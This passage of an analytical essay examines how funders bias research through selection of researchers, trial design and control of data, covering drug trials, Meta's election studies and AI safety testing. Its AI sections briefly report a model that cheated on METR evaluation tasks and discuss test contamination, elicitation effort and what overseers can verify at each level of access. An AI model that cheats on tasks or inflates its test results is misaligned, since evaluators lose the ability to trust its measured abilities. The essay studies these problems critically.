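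### A funder that has to learn

In that simulation, the company knows from the start how favourable each researcher's method is. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) object that no real funder could know this, since the scientists don't know it themselves. They suspected that this assumption was producing the result, so they built a simulation in which the company has to learn which methods are favourable.

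In their model, 100 scientists test a hypothesis that is true but that the company wants people to reject. Each scientist has a fixed chance of confirming it, drawn from a bell curve centred on 55 per cent. In each of 400 rounds, the company decides whom to fund. It becomes more likely to fund a scientist again after a result against the hypothesis, and less likely after a result supporting it. It learns nothing about scientists it hasn't funded. It makes half its choices at random, because otherwise it would commit too early to scientists who had merely been lucky. After each round, all the scientists add the new results to their running totals and believe whichever conclusion has more results in its favour.

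The company still succeeded, which surprised the authors. When it was the only funder, it often prevented the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and when methods were diverse enough, it could lead most of them to believe the wrong answer. Diversity helps the company because it can fund the scientists whose methods tend to give the wrong answer. If the bell curve had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, fewer than one scientist in a hundred would have a method that gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. With a standard deviation of 10 points, about thirty-one in a hundred would.

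They also tried a funder that picks scientists at random. When it was the only funder, every run they show ended with all the scientists believing the truth. When both funders were active, the scientists usually still reached the truth, but more slowly, and in some runs the scientists never fully agreed. Random choice works because it draws on the whole range of methods, which on average favour the truth. In the example of the five laboratories, a lottery that spread another 1,400 patients evenly across the five would lower the pooled rate from 50.5 to about 48 per cent, and the drug would again look worse than no treatment.

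The random funder in the simulation could support as many scientists as the company could, so a small lottery competing with a large industry would presumably do less good. Still, a lottery is more practical than Holman and Bruner's rule of ignoring industry-funded work in one respect, because the agency doesn't need to know who funded what. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that an agency could know this, because researchers so often fail to disclose their funding.

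### What the simulations leave out

Industry scientists often take talk of funding bias as an insult to their integrity. They have less reason to if funding can bias a field in which everyone is honest, as these simulations show. The simulations don't show how often this happens, or how much of the difference between sponsored and independent drug trials it explains. The modelers chose the success rates, grant sizes and turnover rate instead of estimating them from a real field. Holman and Bruner did find broadly the same results when they changed who shared data with whom. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto say that they have not fully explored their own settings, and that their simulation is far simpler than real science.

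The simulation's most important omission is criticism. Its researchers combine everyone's results as if they had all used the same method, and never ask why one colleague keeps getting 55 per cent and another 35. Real researchers do question each other's methods, as did the cardiologists who doubted that counting beats was good enough. They eventually got their trial, and it changed medical practice. A more realistic simulation would let some researchers challenge others' methods, which would probably make the company's task harder. How much harder would depend on whether the other researchers listened to the critics, and heart researchers did not listen for most of the 1980s.

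This omission also limits what the simulations can show about diversity. In both papers, diverse methods made it easier for industry to mislead the field. Longino wanted a wide range of viewpoints in science because people with different assumptions can criticise one another. The simulated researchers can't do this, so the simulations don't test her argument. Uniformity protects the simulated field only because the one method that everyone shares happens to be accurate. If all cardiologists had counted beats from the beginning, the field would have had no diversity, and it wouldn't have mattered which of them the companies funded. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto conclude only that companies can exploit diversity, not that science would be better off without it.

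### Signs of selection in research on social media

If selection is at work in a real field, we would expect a few researchers to get most of the industry money and to become unusually prominent. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found both. The researchers took 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for each author's ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. They counted an author as having a tie if he or she had worked for one of the companies, collaborated with its employees or received its money.

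Of the 1,210 authors, 21 per cent had such a tie, but 49 per cent of the papers had at least one author who did. The researchers added up the years in which each author had funding from a company or collaborated with one. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total. Some of this concentration is automatic, because most authors had no ties. If the fifth with ties had shared the years equally, a tenth of the authors would still have had about half. The rest would be expected if companies returned to the same people.

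Those people also had influence over others' work. Almost all authors with six or more papers in these journals had industry ties, as did 34 per cent of the academics who served as editors. The heart researchers who ended up on advisory panels had similar careers.

The pattern has other possible explanations. Companies may seek out scientists who are already famous, or company data may help scientists write the kind of paper that *Science* accepts. The authors say they can't tell whether industry ties change researchers' priorities or companies choose researchers whose priorities already suit them. They also compared the papers' topics, not their findings. The study does support the doubt about disclosure, since 42 per cent of the papers that explicitly declared no competing interests had ties that the journals' rules covered. A public agency that relied on these declarations to discount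 industry-funded work would miss much of it.

### Who becomes an AI safety researcher

Industrial selection requires researchers who use different methods, funders who can choose among them, and some way for the chosen researchers to increase in number. In AI safety, the third is the best documented. Transformer describes a network in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish their work without leaving it. One programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), matches people early in their careers with mentors. Applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

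Mentors are the people most likely to pass on methods, as the productive researchers do in Holman and Bruner's simulation. When a programme turns away most applicants, its selectors' preferences will have a large effect on who enters the field. The rejection rate doesn't show what those preferences are, and the selectors may simply take the best programmers.

Researchers partly select themselves by outlook before any funder makes a choice. Many prominent researchers say that Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk helped lead them into the field. Until recently, most academics dismissed the subject as a fringe concern. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. People who thought the danger fanciful mostly worked on something else, so even if the field's donors had no opinions, its researchers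 would probably worry more than computer scientists in general. This may be changing, since Saphra also says that safety is now a very popular topic in university departments.

Funders could add to this in opposite directions. Donors who fear a catastrophe may favour worried applicants. An AI developer may prefer to hire people who think that safety research can keep up with the technology, and people who think nobody should build more powerful AI are unlikely to apply there. This is conjecture, because no study appears to have compared the people whom philanthropies or developers accept with those they turn down. Such a study could look at what applicants wrote before and after they applied. If the successful applicants already differed from the rest, that would point to selection, while a difference that appeared only afterwards would suggest that the job or grant had changed them.

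Selecting people by outlook also doesn't necessarily bias their findings. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, newcomers arrive with random beliefs, and evidence gradually corrects those beliefs. The lasting bias comes from their methods, which evidence doesn't correct. A field of worried researchers could still find little to worry about, if their tests could show it.

Researchers with different outlooks may well use different methods, though. Suppose an AI model fails at a dangerous task. One researcher concludes that the model can't do it. Another suspects that it could with better instructions, spends a month trying, and gets it to succeed. The second researcher will find more danger this way than the first, and which of them is closer to the truth depends on how hard real criminals would try. A funder who preferred either kind of researcher would change the field's findings, even if both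 kinds reported everything they did.

Two funders with opposite preferences can leave a field's average correct even though few researchers get results that match it. For example, five teams might test how often an AI model breaks its rules and, because they score its answers differently, get the same five rates as the drug laboratories. If a developer pays for 700 more tests by the team that found 35 per cent, and a philanthropy pays for 700 more by the team that found 55 per cent, the pooled rate is still 45 per cent. But those two teams now run 84 per cent of the tests and may train 84 per cent of the newcomers, while the three teams in the middle run only 16 per cent of the tests. If the developer then doubles its spending, the pooled rate falls to about 42 per cent.

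The evidence of selection by method is better, at least between studies with human subjects and purely computational ones. One researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues lost a grant and had to give up a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that computational research cost less than $1,000 per paper. A laboratory that runs automated tests can therefore publish far more often than one that studies people, and will look more productive to anyone who counts papers. Cardiologists had a similar reason to count heartbeats, whether or not a company preferred that measure.

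Supervisors can add to the effect. Several interviewees said their mentors or institutions discouraged or did not value research on people. One doctoral student planned to work such research into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. In the survey, technical researchers were the least likely to collaborate across disciplines, so they may rarely meet colleagues who would question their methods.

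These accounts come from a few interviewees, who had volunteered and so may have cared more than most about human studies. Other answers suggest the field is less divided. Of the 93 people surveyed, 77 identified with more than one research area, and an interviewee who reviews grant applications had noticed funders becoming more open to social research.

It is also unclear whether a shortage of human studies makes AI look safer or more dangerous than it is. An automated test can miss harm that builds up over months of conversation with a lonely user. It can also count an answer as dangerous when nobody who received it could have used it to cause harm.

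## How study design can favour the funder

Before a drug trial begins, its designers must decide what to compare the drug with, how much of each drug to give, which patients to include, what to measure, how long to continue, and how large a difference will count as meaningful. Each choice can make a favourable result more likely, even if the researchers follow the plan and report every number correctly.

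### Trials in which each company's drug won

By the early 2000s several companies were selling newer antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia and running trials against each other's products. For *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues removed the drug names and doses from the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials. Two physicians who didn't know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured, and in 27 of the 30 they chose the sponsor's drug. Peer review made no visible difference, since 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts also favoured the sponsor's drug.

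Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who funded them. To find out why, two of the researchers read the full reports and looked for choices that might have helped the sponsor.

A company can make a rival drug look worse in a trial by giving too much of it, which adds side effects, or too little, which makes it less effective. Studies from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses add side effects without adding benefit. Its manufacturer ran trials at 2 to 6 milligrams, while some competitors' trials allowed 10 or 12. Some trials limited olanzapine to 15 milligrams a day, below its most effective dose of 20.

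Trial length matters because doctors have to raise the dose of risperidone gradually but can start olanzapine at full strength. In a short trial, patients on olanzapine therefore spend more of the time on an effective dose.

The choice of patients can matter even more. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when some of its newer competitors were tested against it, so some patients had probably already taken it without success. The researchers seldom reported whether they had excluded such people. Suppose two drugs each help 60 per cent of patients who have never taken either, but half the patients in a trial have already tried the older drug and not improved. The older drug now helps only 10 per cent of those patients, while the newer one still helps 60 per cent. The older drug will therefore help 35 per cent of its group and the newer one 60 per cent, although neither is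 better for a new patient.

Heres and colleagues stress that they can't prove any of these choices changed a result. They consider most of the problems subtle and see no attempt to mislead. They add that company trials were often better run than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group.

Later research suggests that some of the sponsors were right. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* combined 78 studies and found olanzapine more effective than both risperidone and quetiapine, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. Companies had funded many of the trials available for such an analysis, so it can't settle the matter alone. But Freudenreich (2026), in *Schizophrenia*, describes SINO, a large trial without industry involvement that also put olanzapine and risperidone ahead of quetiapine. According to Psychiatric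 News' *Are Antipsychotics Equally Effective for Acute Schizophrenia*, the trial enrolled 3,067 hospital patients in China for six weeks. Risperidone's manufacturer and quetiapine's manufacturer both had trials to support their claims, but on this evidence the first was right that its drug beats quetiapine and the second was probably wrong that its drug beats olanzapine.

### Why quality checklists miss these choices

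Randomisation makes the two groups in a trial alike. It would split the patients for whom risperidone had already failed evenly between the groups, but the older drug would still do worse. Blinding stops doctors from treating the groups differently, but blinded doctors can still give a badly chosen dose. A trial with an unfair comparison can therefore still score well on a quality checklist.

Randomisation began as a way to settle disputes between rivals. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017) quote a challenge from the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont, published in 1662. He proposed to divide several hundred poor patients by lot between himself and doctors who believed in bloodletting, with each side staking 300 florins on who would have fewer funerals. Drawing lots would have stopped either side from taking the healthier patients, and each side would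 have treated its own patients as it thought best. In most company trials, by contrast, the company chooses the treatment for both groups.

Heres and colleagues suggest asking the competitor to propose the dose of its own drug. Companies seldom cooperate this closely. Lathyris, Patsopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials*, found that 82 per cent of 577 trials involving large companies had a single industry sponsor. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, found that in only three of 319 trials of competing treatments had two companies jointly paid to test their products against each other.

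Good Laboratory Practice is a quality standard for how toxicology laboratories run and document their studies. Myers and colleagues (2009), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, argue that it is a poor guide to which studies of bisphenol A to trust. Bisphenol A is an industrial chemical that acts like a weak oestrogen. In one study they criticise, researchers also gave mice estradiol, a much stronger oestrogen, to check that the test could detect oestrogenic effects. The mice responded only at 100 to 200 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, although other laboratories had seen mice of the same strain respond to very low doses. Because bisphenol A is usually about a thousand times weaker than estradiol as an oestrogen, Myers and colleagues conclude that the test could not have detected bisphenol A's effects below 10 to 100 milligrams per kilogram,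 far more than people are exposed to.

Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies*, defends the criticised studies, which she directed. She objects that Myers and colleagues overlooked the different roles of exploratory research and studies that follow official testing guidelines. A guideline limits a laboratory's freedom to choose a method that suits its client, but a test that follows one can still be insensitive.

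Poor work can also favour a funder, even when nobody intends it to. *The Toxic Origins of Disease* quotes a bisphenol A researcher who complained that the laboratories hired by the chemical industry to repeat his group's work "had no idea how to do the work". If he was right, the industry still benefited, because a badly run search for harm usually finds none. Similar mistakes in a trial of whether a drug works would hurt the manufacturer.

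Reviewers of existing research also choose which studies to include. A report funded by the American Plastics Council called the evidence for low-dose effects of bisphenol A very weak. In *Bisphenol A*, vom Saal and Hughes (2006) object that the report covered only 19 of a much larger number of studies, and they report that their own review of the wider literature led to the opposite conclusion. They were parties to the dispute, but anyone can check their complaint by reading the studies that the report left out.

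### What counts as success

The choice of outcome seems to matter most when researchers rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as the extra heartbeats that cardiologists counted. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* found no difference in effect size by funder among drug trials that measured outcomes such as death or stroke. In trials that used surrogates such as laboratory tests or scans, treated patients' odds of a good result were 4.1 times the control group's when a company funded the trial and 1.7 times when a non-profit did. Companies did not use surrogates significantly more often than other funders. Companies may have picked more favourable surrogates, or tested drugs that have large effects on laboratory tests.

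A company can also lower the standard its drug has to meet. In a *non-inferiority trial*, a new treatment succeeds if it is not worse than an existing one by more than an agreed margin. Such trials can be useful, since a slightly less effective drug may be safer or cheaper, but the result depends heavily on the margin. Heres and colleagues criticise two trials in which a drug could have succeeded with little more than 60 per cent of its rival's effect.

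Suppose the existing drug lowers a symptom score by 20 points and the new one lowers it by 18, and the difference measured in a trial varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The new drug passes if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for its shortfall is below the margin. With a margin of 8 points, which requires the new drug to keep at least 60 per cent of the old drug's effect, it has an 85 per cent chance of passing. With a margin of 4 points, it has about a 17 per cent chance.

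Flacco and colleagues found that 55 of 57 company-funded noninferiority or equivalence trials gave favourable results. In *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016) calculated that 20 of the 28 trials with other funders in the same sample did too. They also re-examined 175 comparisons from their own earlier research and found that 83 per cent were favourable, with no important difference by funder. So the design tends to favour the new treatment whoever pays, and it is unclear whether companies benefit more than other funders.

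Company trials use non-inferiority and equivalence designs more often than other trials, but this explains little of why their results are more often favourable. In Flacco and colleagues' sample, 31 per cent of company trials used one of these designs, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Trials with these designs were favourable about 20 percentage points more often than trials designed to show that one treatment was better. The 11-point difference in use would therefore produce a gap of only about 2 points in favourable results, whereas the actual gap was almost 20. Flacco and colleagues list other possible reasons for the gap, including better-run trials, more promising drugs and unpublished failures, and say that nobody can yet determine how much each contributes.

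### Did Meta use a lower standard for good news?

Bak-Coleman and colleagues accuse Meta of applying different statistical standards to the benefits and harms of its platforms. In a study of well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a benefit as statistically significant at p < 0.1, rather than the usual 0.05. They used the usual threshold in studies of whether Facebook increased voter turnout. But Meta and outside academics used a stricter method, which corrects for testing many outcomes, in a set of studies on possible harms during the 2020 election. One of these studies found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 per cent among people who left the platform. The uncorrected p was 0.015, but the corrected figure, called q, was 0.076, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant.

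There is good reason to make the correction, because researchers who test 20 unrelated outcomes have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one result with p below 0.05 even if nothing has any effect. One common method multiplies each p by the number of outcomes and divides the product by that p's rank, with the smallest p ranked first. If 0.015 were the smallest of five results, it would become 0.075, which is no longer below 0.05. Researchers who settled on the correction before seeing the data could not have chosen it to make an awkward result about Trump non-significant.

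That defends the election study, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that the studies used different standards. Part of this difference may be innocent, because a study with a single outcome needs no correction and different teams have different habits. Still, correction doesn't explain why the well-being study used a limit of 0.1, and the election result would have met that limit even after correction. (Whether fewer votes for Trump is a harm depends on one's politics, but Meta would presumably rather not have influenced an election in either direction.) A fair test would apply one rule to all of Meta's studies, count the outcomes in each, and see how many of the benefits remained significant.

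Bak-Coleman and colleagues also criticise how studies are timed. Almost everyone already uses social media, so experimenters often ask people to give it up for a few weeks. If polarisation or depression builds up over years, a short break is unlikely to undo it, and the experiment will underestimate the harm. Twitter's study of fact-checking notes measured how much less people engaged with a post after a note appeared. By then most of the sharing had already happened, so the notes looked more useful than they would have if the researchers had counted sharing from the start.

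### What a biased researcher gains by choosing the sample

Readers who know that a company chose the design can discount the result. Di Tillio and colleagues use game theory to work out whether discounting is enough to protect readers. The simplest version of their model comes from Degan, Li and Xie (2019), who tested it in a laboratory.

A company wants a regulator to approve a drug. The population is split evenly between two sites, and at each site the drug is equally likely to work for everyone or for no one. The company can run a trial at only one site. If it chooses the site at random, the trial succeeds half the time. After a success, the regulator knows that the drug works at one site and has an even chance of working at the other, so she expects it to help 75 per cent of the population. After a failure, she expects it to help 25 per cent.

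Now suppose the company secretly learns whether the drug works at one of the sites. It runs the trial there if the drug works and at the other site if it doesn't. The trial now fails only if the drug works at neither site, so it succeeds 75 per cent of the time. A regulator who knows what the company is doing will lower her estimate after a success to 67 per cent, because the drug works at both sites in one of three such cases and at only one site in the other two. After a failure, she knows that the drug helps nobody.

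Her estimates are right on average, so she is not misled, but the company's choice can still leave her worse off. The effect depends on the share of the population that must benefit for her to think the drug worth approving. In the table, her gain is the share who benefit minus the share she requires, averaged over all trials, with rejected drugs counted as zero.

| Share who must benefit | Chance of approval, random site | Chance of approval, chosen site | Regulator's gain, random site | Regulator's gain, chosen site |
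|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 75% | 30 points | 35 points |
| 30% | 50% | 75% | 22.5 points | 27.5 points |
| 60% | 50% | 75% | 7.5 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 50% | 0% | 2.5 points | 0 points |

When the company chooses the site, a lenient regulator gains because a failure becomes much stronger evidence against the drug, but a stricter one loses because a success becomes weaker evidence for it. At 70 per cent both the regulator and the company lose, since she no longer believes any success and rejects every drug. The company would then do better if it could prove that it had chosen the site at random.

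A regulator who wrongly assumes the choice was random still expects a drug to help 75 per cent of patients after a success. If she requires 70 per cent, she will approve drugs that help only 67 per cent on average.

Degan and colleagues had people play both roles. Those playing the researcher mostly chose sites as the theory predicts, but those playing the evaluator departed from it significantly. The researcher always gained from being able to choose, even where the theory predicts that a suspicious evaluator would make him worse off. People don't seem to become as suspicious as they should, even when they know the rules of the game.

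Real funders can also choose their sites. Di Tillio and colleagues cite a study of 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme, covering more than 8 million Americans. The sponsoring company had started at sites where the programme worked unusually well. Results from the first ten sites significantly overstated the average effect at the next 101, as Degan and colleagues report. Enrolling more people at those ten sites would have made the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

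### Choices in AI safety tests

An AI developer that has tested its earlier models knows which *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test questions, its models tend to pass. It can choose among these benchmarks much as the company in the example chooses a site. Publishing a plan before the official test gives limited protection, because the developer can first try different versions of the test in private. Bak-Coleman and colleagues make the same point about social media companies.

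A test's result can depend as much on *elicitation*, the effort to get a model to show what it can do, as on the choice of benchmark. If a model gives working instructions for a cyberattack in 2 per cent of attempts, a tester who asks once will probably get none, while one who asks 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of getting them at least once. A developer has reason to try hard when it wants to advertise its model's programming skill, and less reason when it wants to show that the model is harmless.

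Pass marks raise the same problem as non-inferiority margins. An AI developer might promise that no new model will be much more dangerous than the last, but allow each one to help with dangerous requests up to 2 percentage points more often. Five models in a row could each meet that standard, and the fifth could still help with dangerous requests 10 percentage points more often than the model before the first.

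Researchers can still choose how to score a test after it is over. If a model gives 5 complete and 15 partly useful answers to 100 dangerous requests, its failure rate is 5 per cent or 20 per cent, depending on whether partly useful answers count as failures.

The choice of scoring method can change a result greatly, even when nobody has a motive to bias it. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model sometimes cheated, and METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those attempts.

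METR, which doesn't sell models, gave all three figures and warned that they were not robust. None of the three ways to score cheating is obviously right. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody knows. Leaving those attempts out avoids both mistakes, but may remove mostly the hardest tasks. A developer could publish only one of these figures and defend it in good faith, and readers would not know how different the others were.

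When a developer and an outsider get different results for the same model, their interests are only one possible explanation. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. In April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that had built the test with OpenAI's money, tried the released version of o3 and got about 10 per cent. OpenAI gained from a high score, and the gap is too wide to be due to chance. But the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and Epoch suggested that OpenAI might also have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of problems.

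In a test for dangerous abilities, we would expect a developer's interest to produce the opposite gap, with the outsider finding more of them. An innocent difference could also produce that gap, for example if the outsider knows more about cyberattacks. Other innocent differences could hide it, for example if the outsider has less time or has to test the model with its safeguards switched on.

Heres and colleagues say that only repeating a trial without the suspected flaw could show whether the flaw changed the result. Repeating a drug trial could take years, but repeating an AI test is usually much faster, so a developer and an outside evaluator could swap settings one at a time and see when their results begin to match. If Epoch had given the released o3 as much computing power as OpenAI used, and the model's score had risen from 10 to 20 per cent, computing power would have explained about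 two-thirds of the gap between the two results.

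## How control of data and access limits what can be found

An outside evaluator can swap settings with a developer only if the developer cooperates, and many other checks on sponsored research also depend on cooperation. Outsiders need the data behind a published result to check it, and they need access to the drug, social network or AI model it studied to run a new study that might contradict it. A company that controls both the data and the product can limit what other researchers find without funding them.

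Drug companies usually control the data from their trials but not access to the drug, because others can test it once it is on sale. However, nobody can recheck a company's own trial without its records, so readers could not tell that the early claims about Celebrex were unsupported.

Even the doctors who run a large trial may see too little of the data to judge the result, because the patients are spread across many hospitals and a contract determines who holds the combined records. Suppose a company tests a drug at 40 hospitals, each of which gives the drug to 25 patients and a placebo to 25 others. The drug doubles the risk of death from 2 to 4 per cent. A doctor at one hospital would expect about one death on the drug and either one or none on the placebo, which would not cause alarm. The combined records would show about 40 deaths against 20, a difference that would arise by chance less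 than one time in a hundred. If only the company holds those records, the doctors could in good faith put their names to a paper whose main result they cannot check.

Social media companies control both the data and the means of running new studies on their platforms. A university can't change what Facebook shows to thousands of its users, so it has to ask the company to do it.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

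Before the 2020 United States election, Facebook, now Meta, agreed to study its influence on the election with 17 academics. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University chose the academic members. The founders of Social Science One, an earlier project for sharing Facebook data with researchers, had recommended them to Meta. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, both already had ties to the company and could pick only people who had taken part in Social Science One. Meta also had to approve every experimental design.

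The academics took several precautions. They refused payment, which Tucker told the journalist Kurt Wagner (2020) was "crucial to our independence". They agreed with Meta at the outset that they would publish whatever they found, and they preregistered their studies. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor, followed the project throughout as an independent observer, or rapporteur. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence".

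The first four papers appeared in July 2023. CSMaP's summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from Tucker's side of the collaboration, reports that the platforms' algorithms strongly influenced what people saw, but that changing important parts of them did not sway participants' political attitudes.

Michael Wagner, in a *Science* article quoted by Tech Policy Press, called the project's studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy. But he did not think the project should be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". The political scientist Kevin Munger agreed on both points in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, and joked that you could tell the researchers were independent because the word appeared 18 times in Meta's press release.

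Suppose academics propose ten experiments and a company turns down the three most likely to reveal harm. Even if the other seven are flawless and the academics publish every result, readers will see less evidence of harm than if all ten had been run. Bak-Coleman and colleagues raise this as a possibility but give no example of Meta rejecting a design because it might reveal harm.

The academics did contradict Meta in public, which they probably would not have done if they had been afraid of the company. When Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, described what the studies had found, some researchers and Michael Wagner strenuously disagreed with his account. Columbia Journalism Review also reports that Meta wanted *Science* to add a question mark to "Wired to Split", the journal's headline for the papers, and that the journal considered its presentation fair.

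### The 63 emergency measures

A more serious problem came to light over a year after publication. One of the experiments had given some users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and compared what they saw with what users of the usual algorithmic feed saw. But around the election, Meta had made 63 temporary changes to reduce harmful content on its platforms. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a September 2024 letter to *Science* in which five social scientists pointed out that the study had not accounted for such changes.

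The study had reported that people with the chronological feed saw more untrustworthy content. A hypothetical example shows how the emergency changes to the algorithm could affect that result. Suppose untrustworthy posts normally make up 10 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 8 per cent of the chronological one, and the changes cut the algorithmic feed's share to 5 per cent without affecting the chronological feed. Switching to the chronological feed would then lower people's exposure by 2 percentage points in an ordinary month but raise it by 3 during the emergency. If the emergency lasted for a third of the experiment, the averages would be 8.3 per cent for the algorithmic feed and 8 per cent for the chronological one, and the algorithm would seem to make almost no difference.

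Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the measures secret and compare them to fitting factories with air filters only while somebody measures the pollution. The comparison is a little unfair, because Meta had a good reason to limit false claims about voter fraud after an election whether or not anyone was running an experiment. Courthouse News reports that Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Michael Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed the subject much. He added that this did not help the company when so many people were looking for things it had hidden. The original authors replied to the criticism in their own letter.

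Whether or not the measures were secret, the paper did not disclose them. Preregistration did not help much, because the academics could record their own plans in advance but not the changes that Meta would make to the feed they were studying. One of the project's papers reported three dozen departures from its plan. To interpret the feed experiment, a reader would have needed to know which changes affected the ordinary feed, on which dates and by how much, and only Meta could have known all of that.

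### Data that only the company can check

Social Science One had already shown how hard it is to work with data that somebody else prepares. Its researchers waited almost two years for the data, and had produced several papers before learning that it left out nearly half of the relevant users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say there is no sign that Facebook did this deliberately. But the researchers had nothing to compare the data with, so a deliberate omission would have been just as hard to detect. Facebook said it restricted the data to protect privacy, although it gave less restricted data to private companies for free.

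Ordinary rules for using data can bias results too. Platforms that let researchers download posts typically require them to delete anything the platform later removes. This protects people's privacy, but it also removes the worst posts from the research. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 posts are abusive and the platform takes down 4,000 of those after people have seen them. A researcher who follows the rules will have 1,000 abusive posts among 96,000 and will report a rate of about 1 per cent, when the rate among the posts people saw was 5 per cent.

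Sometimes the company withholds the part of the data that might show harm. In a current project with the Center for Open Science, Meta is giving four laboratories data on its teenage users, but the laboratories may not ask what the teenagers saw or shared. Meta's internal research has found that "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5 per cent of the feeds of teenagers with worries about their bodies, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. The laboratories could find out whether time on the platform is associated with unhappiness, but not whether this kind of content is. If the harm comes from what some teenagers see, an average across all teenagers' hours online could easily miss it.

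Companies can also avoid collecting data, and courts and regulators cannot order them to hand over records that were never made. Four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their claims that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, such as data about children using virtual reality headsets. Meta said that if it had deleted any such data, it did so to protect minors' privacy.

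Limited access to data, and not only industrial distraction, may explain why so much research is about users instead of platforms. Outsiders have mostly had data on what users post and share, and very little on how the algorithms work or what users see. Even a researcher with no industry money would therefore tend to study users. Control of access can thus affect which questions are asked in a way that comparisons of researchers by funder would miss.

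### What each level of access can test

Outsiders can test different claims about an AI model's safety depending on their level of access to it. A model's *weights* are the numbers that store what it has learned. Many models also produce *internal reasoning*, or a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the model answers or acts.

| Access | What a tester can do | A safety claim this can test |
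|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests to the released product and read the replies | The product refuses to help with dangerous requests |
| Unreleased versions, with and without safeguards | Test a model before release, and with its filters off | The model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Internal reasoning | Read the model's working | The model broke a rule by mistake and not knowingly |
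| Weights | Examine the model's inner workings or retrain it | The model's safeguards would survive further training |
| Training records | Look for the examples and rewards that encouraged a behaviour | The developer has removed the cause of a fault |

The public interface is enough to prove that a product sometimes fails, since one dangerous answer will do. It is much less useful for showing that failures are rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p, the chance that a tester sees none in n attempts is

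(1 − p)^n

which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. A tester who gets 1,000 refusals in a row can therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a million dangerous requests would still produce 1,000 dangerous answers. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the tester would need about three million attempts, and many developers limit how many requests an account can send.

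A tester with only the public interface also can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. If a product refuses to write an attack on a computer network, the model may be unable to write one, or a filter may have blocked it. The difference matters if someone might steal the model or get past the filter. Researchers can find out by testing a version without filters, but the result applies only to that version. If the developer keeps training the model after the test, people are no longer using what the researchers studied, which is the same problem Meta's emergency changes created.

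A model's written reasoning helps distinguish an accident from a deliberate violation, though it may omit something that influenced the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with enough computing power experiment on those models as freely as a university could study Effexor. Publishing the weights also lets criminals remove the safeguards, so a developer with a dangerous model can have good reasons to keep its weights private.

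Training records are the most important data for answering questions about causes. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation of a misbehaving AI should examine whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. Without training records, outsiders may be able to show that a model no longer misbehaves in their tests but not that the developer has removed the fault.

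Problems can also arise when a developer has access to a test built by outsiders. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and any developer that funds a test may want to see the questions and answers. If it gets them, it could train its model on them, even by accident, and the score would then overstate the model's ability. The test's builders can guard against this by withholding some questions. Suppose a model solves 120 of 240 problems that its developer could see and 18 of 60 that it couldn't. If the two sets are equally hard, the gap between 50 and 30 per cent is good evidence that the model had an unfair advantage on the first set.

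### Terms of use and legal threats

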